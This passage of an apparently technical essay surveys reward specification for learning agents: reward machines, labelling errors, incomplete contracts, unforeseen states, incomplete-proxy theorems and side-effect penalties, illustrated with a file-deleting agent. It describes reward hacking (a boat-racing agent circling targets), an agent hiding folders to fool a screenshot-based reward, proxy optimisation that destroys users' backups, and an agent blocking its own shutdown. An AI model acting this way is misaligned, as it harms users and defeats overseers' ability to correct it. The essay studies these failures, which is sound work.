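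A reward machine organizes this kind of memory. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a compact definition, which in slightly different notation has these parts:

- a finite set *U* of machine states, with an initial state *u*₀
- a set *P* of named facts, whose subsets are the labels that the machine can read
- a transition function *δ*: *U* × 2ᴾ → *U*, which gives the next machine state
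- an output function *σ*: *U* × 2ᴾ → ℝ, which gives the reward

Here 2ᴾ is the set of all subsets of *P*. A separate labelling function *L* maps each step in the environment to a label ℓ, the set of named facts that hold at that step. A machine in state *u* then outputs the reward *σ*(*u*, ℓ) and moves to state *δ*(*u*, ℓ).

The folder example needs two facts, *b* for "a backup has just finished" and *d* for "the folder has just been deleted". The machine has three states: *u*₀ (no backup), *u*₁ (backup made) and *u*₂ (folder gone).

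| Machine state | Label | Reward | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₀ | {*b*} | 0 | *u*₁ |
| *u*₀ | {*d*} or {*b*, *d*} | −10 | *u*₂ |
| *u*₁ | {*d*} or {*b*, *d*} | +1 | *u*₂ |
| Any | Any other label | 0 | Unchanged |

If nothing happens in step 1, a backup finishes in step 2, nothing happens in step 3 and the agent deletes the folder in step 4, the rewards for the four steps are 0, 0, 0 and +1. If the agent deletes the folder before a backup finishes, it gets −10. A backup that finishes in the same step as the deletion does not count, because the copy may be incomplete.

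The reward depends on history, but it is Markov once the agent's state includes the environment state *s* and the machine state *u*, so standard learning algorithms apply. *Reward Machines* (2020), by Toro Icarte and colleagues, also uses the machine's structure to speed up learning. For example, after one deletion without a backup, the algorithm can compute the reward the same deletion would have earned in *u*₁ and learn from that as well.

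The machine records only the changes that the designer included. If the company overwrites the backup, the machine stays in *u*₁ and gives a reward of +1 for a deletion that destroys the last copy. The designer can add a fact for "the backup has been overwritten" and a transition from *u*₁ to *u*₀, but first has to realize that the backup could be overwritten.

A reward machine that calculates every reward correctly may still store too little for the agent to act well. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that sees only which of four areas it is in. It must collect a key, use it to enter a locked room and reach the toilet there, then sit on a sofa in another room. The reward depends on whether the agent reached the toilet before it sat down, so the smallest correct reward machine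 has two states and does not record the key. But the agent cannot tell from its current area whether the locked door will open. Wu and colleagues therefore add a second automaton, a "transition machine", to store the facts needed to predict what the agent will observe next.

### How large the machine becomes

Suppose the agent manages ten folders, and deleting any one of them earns +1 if that folder has a backup and −10 if it doesn't. Before the first deletion, any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of folders may have backups. Any two of these sets differ in at least one folder, and deleting that folder must earn +1 in one case and −10 in the other. If the machine were in the same state in both cases, it would read the same label and give the same reward. Each set therefore needs its own machine state, so the machine needs at least 1,024 states. By the same argument, *n* independent facts can require 2ⁿ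 states.

The machine needs far fewer states if the facts are not independent. If the agent always backs up the folders in a fixed order, the machine only has to store how many the agent has backed up, which takes eleven states before the first deletion.

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) runs several reward machines in parallel and adds up their weighted rewards. Ten copies of the folder machine require writing down only thirty states. Together the copies can be in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of states, and the agent still has to learn what to do in the ones it meets. Adding the rewards works here because each folder's reward depends only on its own backup. If deleting one folder were safe only when another had a backup, the two machines could not be separate, just as a sum of separate features cannot represent a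 fact whose importance depends on another fact.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also define events by formulas over the recent past, such as "a backup finished at some point in the last ten minutes". Translating such formulas into a reward machine typically produces a large automaton that is hard to interpret, so they have the labelling function evaluate the formulas directly. This makes the reward machine smaller, but the labelling function has to keep a record of the past.

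Some rules require more memory than any finite machine has. Parac and Ardon (2026) note in *RM-VLM* that reward machines cannot express properties such as counting. For example, if an agent must never have made more deletions than backups, the reward machine would need a separate state for every possible surplus of backups, and there is no limit to that surplus unless the designer sets a maximum.

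### The facts must have names

A reward machine defines a reward only when combined with a labelling function. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) calls the combination a "labelled reward machine". If one labelling function reports a backup whenever a backup file appears, and another does so only after checking that the file opens, the same machine defines a different reward with each.

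The designer must also name the facts in advance. A list of facts is much shorter than a list of states, but both omit anything nobody thought of, such as an unforeseen court order.

A designer could avoid choosing facts by labelling each step with its full state, action and next state. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, describe labels as knowledge that the user provides, and suggest this method as a fallback when the user has none. These labels keep everything the state records, but with 1,000 states and ten actions there could be ten million of them, and most would never appear in training.

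Even a well-chosen fact is useful only if something can detect it. Suppose a detector wrongly reports a backup in 1 per cent of steps, independently each time. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A single false report moves the folder machine into *u*₁, where it stays, so the mistake affects every later decision about the folder. In 2020, *Reward Machines* left open how to update a machine when a detector might be wrong, and reported that nobody knew how to learn a machine and its labelling function at the same time.

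### Learning the machine and its labels

Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn the reward machine together with the mapping from observations to symbols. A neural network turns each observation into probabilities over a set of symbols, which have no meaning at first. Two other sets of learned parameters determine how each symbol changes the machine state and what reward each machine state gives. Training adjusts all three to predict the rewards in recorded episodes, and the agent then uses the estimated machine state as memory.

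They tested this on navigation tasks where the agent had to visit items, sometimes in a set order and sometimes while avoiding others. The agent received either its coordinates or a 64-by-64-pixel image. The method generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent neural networks, a standard form of learned memory, and the advantage was largest when there were items to avoid. Increasing the machine from five states to thirty made little difference. The designers no longer had to say what the symbols meant, but they still had to supply the correct number of symbols, five. Dewidar and Umili call this requirement unrealistic for many practical problems.

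The method also needs a source of correct rewards, because it learns which parts of the past matter from how they change the reward. If no training episode includes a court order, or if the rewards do not depend on court orders, nothing leads the network to create a symbol for them. The method can therefore recover only context that the rewards already reflect.

Random rewards cause a different problem for learned reward machines. Suppose two identical histories earn 0.95 and 1.05 because of noise. An ordinary reward machine outputs a single number for each history, so it can't fit both. With more data, an algorithm may keep adding states to explain differences that the past didn't cause. Corazza and colleagues, who first published this work in 2022 and later extended it, use machines that output a probability distribution instead. Their algorithm looks for the smallest machine whose average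 rewards are within a known margin of the observed ones.

They tested it in a mining game, where the agent must find equipment, collect ore and take it to a market with varying prices. The new algorithm learned the best policy faster than one that replayed each surprising episode 20 times and averaged the results. An older algorithm that assumed noise-free rewards inferred larger and larger machines until it ran out of time. In a farming game, where exact repeats of an episode were rare, the replaying algorithm stalled because it needed five samples of the same episode. Without noise, all three performed about equally well. The new algorithm requires the maximum size of the noise as an input, and it can only distinguish histories whose labels differ.

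### Building the machine from a task description

Parac and Ardon use a large language model to identify the relevant facts from written task descriptions and write a reward machine for each task. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then acts as the labelling function, which indicates when each fact holds.

In 120 attempts across twelve tasks, the language model found all the facts the tasks required, and 114 of its machines gave the same rewards as the expert-written ones. The other six were malformed. When experts supplied the facts, all 120 machines were correct. These results are encouraging for cases where the description states the context, as these did with conditions such as "always go to red objects before blue objects". Parac and Ardon did not test whether the model would add an important condition that nobody had mentioned.

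They trained agents separately, using facts and reward machines that experts had written, so the success rates below measure the labelling and the use of memory. The comparison methods had no reward machine and either copied recorded behaviour or used the vision-language model to judge progress or success on the whole task.

| Setting | Success with a reward machine | Best comparison method on each task |
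|---|---|---|
| Grid world (four tasks) | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| Simulated robot arm (four tasks) | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.02 to 0.73 |
| Three-dimensional rooms (four tasks) | 0.56 to 0.93 | 0.18 to 0.44 |

In the grid world and the rooms, the comparison agents also had memory, from a recurrent policy, but they still did much worse. Memory therefore does not seem to be enough when the reward is a poor guide to progress.

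Parac and Ardon handle labelling errors by keeping a probability for each machine state. Suppose there is no backup at first and one finishes in 1 per cent of steps. The detector reports 95 per cent of real backups and gives a false report in 1 per cent of the other steps. After a single report, the probability of a backup is 0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.0099), or about 49 per cent. Deleting the folder would then have an expected reward of about −4.6, whereas an agent that assumed the report was correct would expect +1.

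Their method also uses knowledge of the environment, for example that a locked drawer has to be unlocked before it can open. On a robot task that involved closing and locking a drawer and a window, success was 0.16 when the machine accepted every label as correct, 0.53 with the method, and 0.97 with perfect labels. This was the only task that required the vision-language model to recognize a closed drawer and a closed window, the facts it detected least reliably. The method also needs episodes with correct labels to estimate how often the detector is wrong about each fact.

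### One image, several situations

A labelling function that reads images can use only the information in those images, and a reward computed directly from an agent's observations has the same limit. Let *Z*(*s*) be the observation the agent receives in state *s*, such as a camera image or a screenshot. If two states have the same *Z*(*s*), a reward computed only from *Z*(*s*) must be the same in both. For example, a screenshot of a file list without the folder looks the same whether or not a backup exists. If the intended reward is +1 with a backup and −10 without one, the closest single number is −4.5, which is wrong by 5.5 in both cases. People who judge an AI system's work after seeing only part of the situation have the same difficulty.

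The essay *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* describes a hypothetical reward that scores each camera image as a wise and moral person would after careful thought. Even that person could not say how good it is for the camera to show a black image, because that depends on what is happening in the world. Similarly, an image of people dying might be real or an expert fake.

A reward can be wrong for some states without causing bad behaviour if the agent cannot reach those states. In a discussion of the essay, one reader considers an agent that should gather all the blue blocks in a room and is rewarded for seeing blue. This might work if the agent can only pick up and move blocks, but not if it also has blue paint. Likewise, a reward for screenshots without the folder may work until the agent finds the command for hiding folders. The designer therefore has to know what the agent can do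 before deciding whether a reward is safe. In a related result, Abel and colleagues prove that, even when the agent can fully observe the state, a task may be expressible by some reward in each of several environments but by no single reward in all of them.

The essay limits its argument to rewards for single observations or short sequences of them, and accepts that the problem probably becomes easier when observations contain more information. For example, a recording that shows the backup finishing before the deletion gives an evaluator information that the final screenshot lacks, though it would not show permission given by phone.

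Another reader suggests basing the reward on the agent's internal model of the world, which might represent the backup even when the screen does not. The essay's author replies that the model would have to distinguish what people want from everything that resembles it. The file agent's model, for example, would have to distinguish a working backup from a file that only looks like one, even when the agent would get more reward by confusing them.

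## Why the relevant states cannot all be listed

Reward tables, features and reward machines all depend on a designer who names the facts that matter. The argument that no designer can name them all runs as follows:

- The value of an outcome depends on its context.
- Any list of the relevant contexts leaves some out.
- Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, including behaviour in contexts that the list leaves out.
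- A reward built from such a list will therefore sometimes reward the wrong thing.

The folder example shows that value depends on context. The claim that the relevant states cannot all be listed needs more support, because a court order is easy to add to the list once somebody has mentioned it.

### The qualification problem

The computer scientist John McCarthy ran into this difficulty when he tried to write common-sense knowledge as logical rules. For example, the rule that a rowing boat will get people across a river holds only if the boat has oars, the oars are unbroken and they fit the rowlocks. Someone can always think of a further condition, such as a hull that does not leak. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. His remedy was to let a program assume that the only obstacles are those implied by the facts it has, and to withdraw the conclusion that the boat will work if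 new facts imply a leak.

Rewards, which score whether a result is good, have the same growing list of exceptions as McCarthy's rules about whether an action will work. A deletion is right if the user asked for it and a backup exists, unless a court has ordered the company to keep the folder, or an intruder is using the user's account, or the backup is encrypted and the only key is in the folder. McCarthy's remedy of assuming there are no further exceptions is less useful here, because a reward function built on that assumption gives +1 for the deletion and cannot withdraw the point later.

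The qualification problem is an observation about such lists, and nobody has proved that it affects every task. The rules of chess determine every legal position and who has won, so a complete reward for winning is easy to write. But a file agent's work is affected by courts, colleagues and new software, and no rulebook covers all of them.

Leaving a state off the list amounts to giving it a probability of zero, and Schipper shows that this can make consistent choices look inconsistent. In one example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, but would also rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". No probabilities for the three colours fit both choices. Schipper then allows for a slight doubt about the experimenter's description by adding one brown ball to the 90, which wins for bets on red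 and bets on "green or blue". With 30 balls of each listed colour and a prize of $100, a bet on red is worth about $34 and a bet on green about $33, while "green or blue" is worth about $67 and "red or blue" about $66, so these probabilities fit both choices.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a boat-racing game in which OpenAI trained a system using the game's points as the reward. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. Training strengthened whatever behavior earned points, so the system could come to exploit a gap in the reward without a deliberate search for one.

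A gap does no harm if the situations it covers never arise and the agent cannot bring them about. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that the reward will sometimes be wrong, but it does not show how often this will happen or how much damage will follow.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Economists and legal scholars have studied the same difficulty in contracts. A complete contingent contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It has no clause for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for peas that arrive rotten, although the parties would not want to insist on delivery after the hurricane or payment for rotten peas.

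Their table matches the reasons for incomplete contracts with reasons for faulty rewards. The version below adds an example for the file agent.

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are faulty | Example for the file agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality: nobody thinks of every contingency | Bounded rationality, which leads to harmful side effects | The designer never thought of court orders |
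| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly | The designer knows that shared folders need a special rule but has no time to write it |
| The parties cannot describe a condition, or a court cannot verify it | Nobody knows how to implement the reward | "Delete only what the user will never miss" |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward | The designer corrects a first version after complaints |
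| The parties expect a court to settle disputes | The designer expects a third party to fill the gaps | An administrator rules on doubtful deletions |
| Strategic behaviour | Deliberate hiding of information from the learner, or an agent that protects its current reward | The designer hides which machine the agent is training on, so that its habits carry over to others |

Some of these gaps are deliberate. A designer who will know more next month may be right to leave a question open, provided the agent cannot do much damage before then. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should look for the best incomplete reward.

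The comparison with contracts has limits, some of which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out. A human agent has her own interests, and much of contract theory is about aligning them with the employer's. An AI system gets its goal from its designer, so the relationship is in principle cooperative. Conflict appears only once the system has begun training on a reward that differs from the intended one.

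Social and legal penalties also help fill the gaps in human contracts. In the earlier vase example, a person hired to move the boxes would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't mention it, because she expects blame, a bill for the damage or the loss of future work. The robot has no such expectations, so the same gap is more dangerous in a reward function than in a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to fill gaps by learning a community's norms, but they accept that penalties such as damages and lost business are hard to apply to a machine.

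Weaker incentives, which economists sometimes recommend, also work differently for machines. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's explanation of why a school might pay teachers a fixed salary rather than a bonus for test scores. A bonus would draw effort away from things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. But if an agent is rewarded only for free disk space, halving the reward changes nothing, because the same policy maximizes both the full reward and the halved one. A smaller reward for disk space helps only when the agent has other rewards to weigh against it.

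### The objection from Maskin and Tirole

Some economists doubt that unforeseen states matter even for contracts. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue that people care about states only because of the payoffs they bring, so parties who can foresee the possible payoffs can write a contract about those and fill in the physical details later.

In the simplest example, a buyer will need one unit of some good, but nobody can say in advance which one. The right good will be worth *v* to her and any other will be worth nothing. The contract lets the seller propose a good when the time comes, and the buyer pays *v* if she accepts it and nothing if she rejects it. The seller therefore has a reason to propose the right good, even though the contract does not describe it.

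When the payoffs themselves are uncertain, the contract must give the parties a reason to reveal them. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, sets the price as the sum of the buyer's announced value, the seller's announced cost and a constant. The buyer would therefore like to understate her value. If her value is $10 and she announces $6, the seller can challenge her by offering a choice between no trade and buying the good for $8. A buyer with a value of $6 would refuse, but this buyer gains $2 by accepting. Accepting exposes the lie, and she also has to pay the seller a fine. If she had announced $10, no such offer could have exposed her, and a seller who challenged her anyway would have had to pay twice the fine he collected. The buyer can challenge the seller's announced cost in the same way. If the fines are large enough, both tell the truth.

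The general theorem holds under conditions that Maskin and Tirole set out with care. The main ones are:

- Before the state is known, the parties can assign probabilities to their possible payoffs.
- Once the state is known, both parties know it and know each other's payoffs.
- A court can check whether a proposed action is feasible.
- The contract does not need to treat two states differently when they differ only in ways that affect nobody's payoffs.
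- The parties can commit themselves not to renegotiate.

The condition about states with the same payoffs excludes some ordinary cases. Suppose a worker makes a widget that is blue if he works and red if he shirks. Nobody cares about the colour, but a contract that pays only for blue widgets would reward effort and protect the worker from bad luck with quality. If nobody foresees the colours, his pay has to depend on quality, and he bears that risk. For a file agent, a log entry that shows whether it checked the backup could serve the same purpose as the colour.

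The main reply to Maskin and Tirole is about renegotiation. Oliver Hart and John Moore make it in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), using a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. As Maskin explains, their argument and a similar one by Ilya Segal assume that the parties cannot promise never to renegotiate. The fine for a failed challenge has to go to an outsider, because if it went to the buyer, she could profit by refusing the $8 offer and making a valid challenge fail. But just before the seller pays, both parties would rather share the money than give it away, so they cancel the contract, and the buyer may again gain from lying. In these models, which have a vast number of possible states, such a contract is no better than having no contract.

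Maskin answers with a random fine. Suppose the seller whose challenge fails must toss a coin and either pay the buyer $100 or receive $100 from her. The buyer gains nothing on average, so she has no reason to make a valid challenge fail. But if the seller has $100 and values wealth by its square root, the gamble gives him an expected utility of 0.5 × √200, or about 7.07, the same as having $50 for certain. The coin toss therefore hurts him as much as a $50 fine without rewarding her. This removes the need for a promise not to renegotiate, as long as the parties dislike risk. Maskin concedes that real people may not be able to foresee payoffs.

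The objection partly applies to AI training. A user who sees the result of each deletion can score it without a list of states. If she learns that the agent destroyed evidence, she can score the deletion −10 even though nobody had thought of court orders. If the agent has no interests of its own, the designer may not need fines to get the truth from it.

Training differs from a contract in its timing, however. The parties to a contract fill in the details after the state is known and before they act, whereas training shapes behaviour using only the states that come up during training. If no protected folder comes up, the agent is never scored on how it treats one, and it may delete the first one it meets in use without asking anybody. The user may also be unaware of the court order when she gives her score, which breaks the condition that both parties know the state. According to a library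 summary of *Indescribability and asymmetric information at the contracting stage* (2008), the theorem assumes equal information both when the parties sign and when they trade.

Maskin and Tirole therefore give a good answer to the claim that designers must describe every state, but their argument does not solve the problem for a reward function that the designer fixes in advance and never revises.

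### Reasoning about states nobody has thought of

If some states will always be missing, a designer might want a principled way to allow for them. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) surveys early attempts to do this and comments on the obstacles to using them in contract theory.

A list of states can be incomplete or too coarse. Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, gives the example of a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. Her list is incomplete if she has not thought of tsunamis, and too coarse if she has thought of "a tsunami" but not of the directions it might come from. Dietrich also distinguishes overlooking something from being unable to imagine it, which he calls radical unawareness. A second reviewer might remind a designer about court orders, but could not warn her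 about a kind of software that nobody has conceived.

A designer can allow for missing states simply by adding a catch-all state, "something not on this list", with a probability *q* and a value. Suppose a deletion is worth 0.45 on average over the listed states, as in the earlier example where 95 per cent of deletions are right. If a deletion in an unlisted state is worth −10, deleting is better than leaving the folder alone when 0.45(1 − *q*) − 10*q* > 0, or when *q* is below about 4.3 per cent. If it is worth −1,000, *q* must be below about 0.045 per cent. The designer has little basis for choosing *q* or the value of a deletion in an unlisted state, because both depend on states she has not thought of.

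The designer cannot even tell from the catch-all which action is cautious. In some unlisted state, a privacy law might require the company to delete the folder that day, so leaving it alone would be a mistake. When the designer discovers a new state, she can take it out of the catch-all and give it a separate value, but she still has to decide how much of *q* to move with it.

A coarse state is more informative. "Somebody else needs this folder" covers a court, an auditor and a colleague, so the designer can penalize the deletion without foreseeing each case. When she learns more, she can split the state and give the parts different values. Splitting it can also change how likely she thinks the whole state is. In an earlier version of his paper, Dietrich imagines someone who thinks a war between two countries is likely, but that neither country is likely to attack the other. After considering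 the two attacks separately, this person thinks war is unlikely.

Other models describe how a list of states grows. *States of nature and the nature of states* (Karni, 2017) builds states from actions and consequences, as Schipper does. With two actions, "delete" and "keep", and two consequences, "the user is content" and "the user is harmed", there are again four states. If the designer discovers a third consequence, "the company breaks the law", there are 3² = 9 states, five of them new. If she instead discovers a third action, such as moving the folder to an archive, there are 2³ = 8 states, which only split each of the original four in two.

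Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose a rule called reverse Bayesianism for revising probabilities after such discoveries. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, someone who rules out a state shares its probability among the remaining states in proportion to their current probabilities. Under reverse Bayesianism, someone who discovers a new state takes its probability from the old states in the same way. Suppose the designer gave "the deletion is right" 95 per cent and "the deletion is wrong" 5 per cent, and then learns about court orders and gives them 2 per cent. The old states fall to 93.1 and 4.9 per cent, and the ratio between them is still 19 to 1.

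This seems reasonable when the designer learns nothing about the old states from the discovery. If she also learns that courts make companies keep extra backups, she should think that more of the other deletions are safe, so the old ratio is no longer right.

Dietrich reaches a similar rule for probabilities and adds one for utilities. After a discovery, people may rescale the utilities of familiar outcomes but must keep their order and the relative sizes of the gaps. If a wanted deletion was worth +1, leaving the folder alone 0 and a bad deletion −10, the gap between leaving it alone and a bad deletion must remain ten times the gap between leaving it alone and a wanted deletion. A further rule keeps some probabilities fixed, which Dietrich interprets as objective risks. Learning about court orders, for instance, would not change the chance that a fair coin lands heads.

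None of these rules produces the 2 per cent or the penalty for destroying evidence. The designer has to supply both after she discovers the state, which she cannot use the rules to predict. Karni reports that he and Vierø also model people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine. That expectation gives a designer reason to be cautious in general, but it would not help her identify the folder that a court has protected. An agent with a fixed policy cannot apply the rules itself, so someone has to notice the new state, revise the reward and retrain the agent.

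### What an omitted attribute can cost

An overlooked court order does harm only when a folder is under one. Leaving something out of a reward is more dangerous when the agent can earn more by using it up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this case with a model that has these parts:

- A state *s* lists the levels of *L* attributes, such as free disk space, and people prefer more of each.
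- A continuous utility function *U*(*s*) represents what people want, and it rises with every attribute.
- A state is feasible if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. The function *C* is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so once resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute *i* has a floor *b*ᵢ below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy reward depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*, and rises with each of them.
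- The agent moves through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest possible value, or keeps raising it forever if there is no highest value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the agent settles on one state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the agent could lower one of those attributes, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and get a higher reward.

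Suppose the file agent affects two attributes, free disk space *x* and the protection of the user's files *y*. They share limited storage, so *x* + *y* ≤ 10. Protection falls as the agent deletes backups, and goes below zero when the agent starts deleting files that have no copy. Each attribute is worth 3 points per unit up to 4 units, and 1 point per unit after that. *U* is the sum of the two values. The proxy rewards only free disk space, and the agent starts at *x* = 2 and *y* = 8.

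| Disk space *x* (the proxy) | Protection *y* | True utility *U* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 + 16 = 22 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 + 14 = 26 |
| 6 | 4 | 14 + 12 = 26 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 + 6 = 22 |
| 10 | 0 | 18 + 0 = 18 |
| 20 | −10 | 28 − 30 = −2 |

At first the agent does some good, because the user was short of disk space. After *x* = 6, each extra unit of space adds 1 point of true utility but removes 3 through lost protection, while the proxy keeps rising. If protection has a floor *b* of 4 or less, the agent ends at *y* = *b* with a true utility of 18 + 2*b*. This can be arbitrarily low if the floor is low enough. For example, it is below −100 when *b* is less than −59.

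The main theorem gives the exact condition for this to happen with every incomplete proxy. For each level of utility *u*, the set of states that satisfy *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and have a utility of at least *u*, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Here, this means that the set includes its boundary and that no attribute can rise or fall without limit inside it. Loosely, any sufficiently large change is either impossible or bad. The condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that, for any proxy that omits an attribute and any *u*, the agent eventually pushes utility below *u*, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

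Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler test, which is sufficient but not necessary. Roughly, when utility and resource use are sums of separate terms, the test is met if the extra utility per unit of resources keeps falling towards zero as each attribute increases. Raising any attribute further then eventually uses more resources than the added utility justifies.

A system that recommends content illustrates the theorem. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility *U* is the sum of the four levels. The squares of the levels can add up to at most 100, so the best state has each at 5 and a total of 20. If the designers reward only two attributes and the other two fall to zero, the total can be at most about 14.1. In the simulation, where the designers reward revenue and engagement quality,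 utility rises, levels off and then drops. Rewarding any other pair also ends in a loss.

An incomplete proxy can be harmless if the assumptions of the disk example change. If each unit of space and each unit of protection is always worth one point, then *U* = *x* + *y* = 10 everywhere along the storage limit, so rewarding space alone does not lower utility. If a unit of protection is always worth three points and a unit of space one, rewarding protection alone raises utility by two points for every unit the agent moves from space to protection. In both cases the compactness condition fails, because the attributes can move without limit in opposite directions while utility stays the same or rises.

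The theorem also does not apply if the attributes do not compete. An agent that frees space by clearing a cache nobody needs has no reason to touch the backups. Because the theorem is about what happens eventually, an agent that stops early may still do good. In the example, halting the agent between *x* = 4 and *x* = 6 would have given the highest possible utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss is also avoidable if the agent keeps the omitted attributes unchanged, or if the designer keeps updating the proxy.

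The outcome also depends on the floor for protection. Suppose the company keeps backups on a server that the agent cannot change, which guarantees a protection level of at least 3. The agent then ends at *x* = 7 and *y* = 3 with a true utility of 24, up from 22 at the start, although its reward still leaves out protection.

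## Acting in states the reward function did not anticipate

A reward function assigns a number to every state the agent can reach, including states the designer never considered. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a fact that no feature represents adds zero, so the overlooked court order does not change the reward for a deletion.

The effect of a default reward of zero depends on the other rewards. Suppose a designer gives a robot +1 for reaching a target, +0.1 for each step on dirt and −0.2 for each step on grass. Terrain the reward function doesn't list gets 0, so the robot prefers it to grass. If the designer subtracts 0.5 from all three numbers, the robot still ranks routes of equal length over dirt and grass in the same order, but unlisted terrain now earns more than dirt as well.

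A learned feature can produce any number when its input is unfamiliar. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who trains a classifier to recognize grass and dirt and bases a robot's reward on its output. When the robot encounters lava, the classifier still returns some label, and if that label has a high reward, the robot drives into the lava. Reward models fitted to human judgments can also be wrong on unfamiliar input.

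Designers have tried to handle the missing states without listing them, either by penalizing the agent for changing things or by treating the written reward as evidence of the intended one.

### Penalizing change

An agent that leaves omitted attributes as they were avoids the losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, and a designer can encourage this without naming the attributes by penalizing change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent the reward

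*R* − *λd*(*s*; *s′*)

where *s* is the state after the agent acts, *s′* is a baseline state, *d* measures how far *s* deviates from *s′*, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is a *λ* that stops an agent from breaking a vase to shorten its walk but lets it break eggs to make an omelette.

A poor baseline can make the agent behave worse than it would with no penalty.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Unwanted behaviour |
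|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state at the start of the task | The agent takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it |
| Inaction | The state if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these, but the comparison can miss delayed effects |

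The vase would have broken without the agent, so under the inaction baseline an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty for the rescue only once.

Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by what the agent can still reach. Let *ρ*(*x*; *y*) be the highest average value of *γ*ᵣᴺ that any policy achieves, where *N* is the number of steps from state *x* to state *y*. With *γ*ᵣ = 1, this is the probability of ever reaching *y*, and with a smaller *γ*ᵣ, distant states count for less. Relative reachability is the average loss over all the states in *S*:

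*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) × the sum over *y* of max(*ρ*(*s′*; *y*) − *ρ*(*s*; *y*), 0)

A simpler penalty measures how hard it is to return to the baseline state. Any irreversible act raises this penalty to its maximum, so an agent that has to break one vase would receive the same penalty for breaking a hundred.

To catch delayed effects, the stepwise version forecasts what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. If the states in that forecast are *s*₀ = *s*, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, it replaces *ρ*(*s*; *y*) with

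(1 − *γ*)(*ρ*(*s*₀; *y*) + *γρ*(*s*₁; *y*) + *γ*²*ρ*(*s*₂; *y*) + …)

and does the same for *s′*.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties in small gridworlds, choosing the best *λ* for each and averaging over 20 runs. They scaled performance so that 1 was the desired behaviour and 0 the unwanted one. In the sushi task, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with relative reachability scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the other two. In another task, the agent had to move a box without pushing it into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck. Agents with no penalty or with the simpler measure scored 0, while those with relative reachability scored close to 1 with every baseline. Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline did well in all three main tasks.

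These agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. The method also compares every pair of states, which is not feasible in larger environments. Doing nothing can also be a bad standard of comparison. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes, so the method would not penalize an agent for spilling coffee in the car it is driving.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

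*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that designers will correct a faulty reward once they see the results, so the agent should stay able to pursue the corrected reward. Nobody knows that reward in advance, but breaking a factory machine, for example, interferes with so many goals that it probably interferes with the right one.

Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses *n* auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the highest total the agent could earn under the *i*th of these after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. Then

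Penalty(*s*, *a*) = |*Q*₁(*s*, *a*) − *Q*₁(*s*, ∅)| + … + |*Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ₙ(*s*, ∅)|

Scale(*s*) = *Q*₁(*s*, ∅) + … + *Q*ₙ(*s*, ∅)

and the agent's reward is *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*)/Scale(*s*).

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that blocks its own shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also get in the way of changes people want. A file agent might incur a penalty for creating a missing backup, because the backup lets it do more later.

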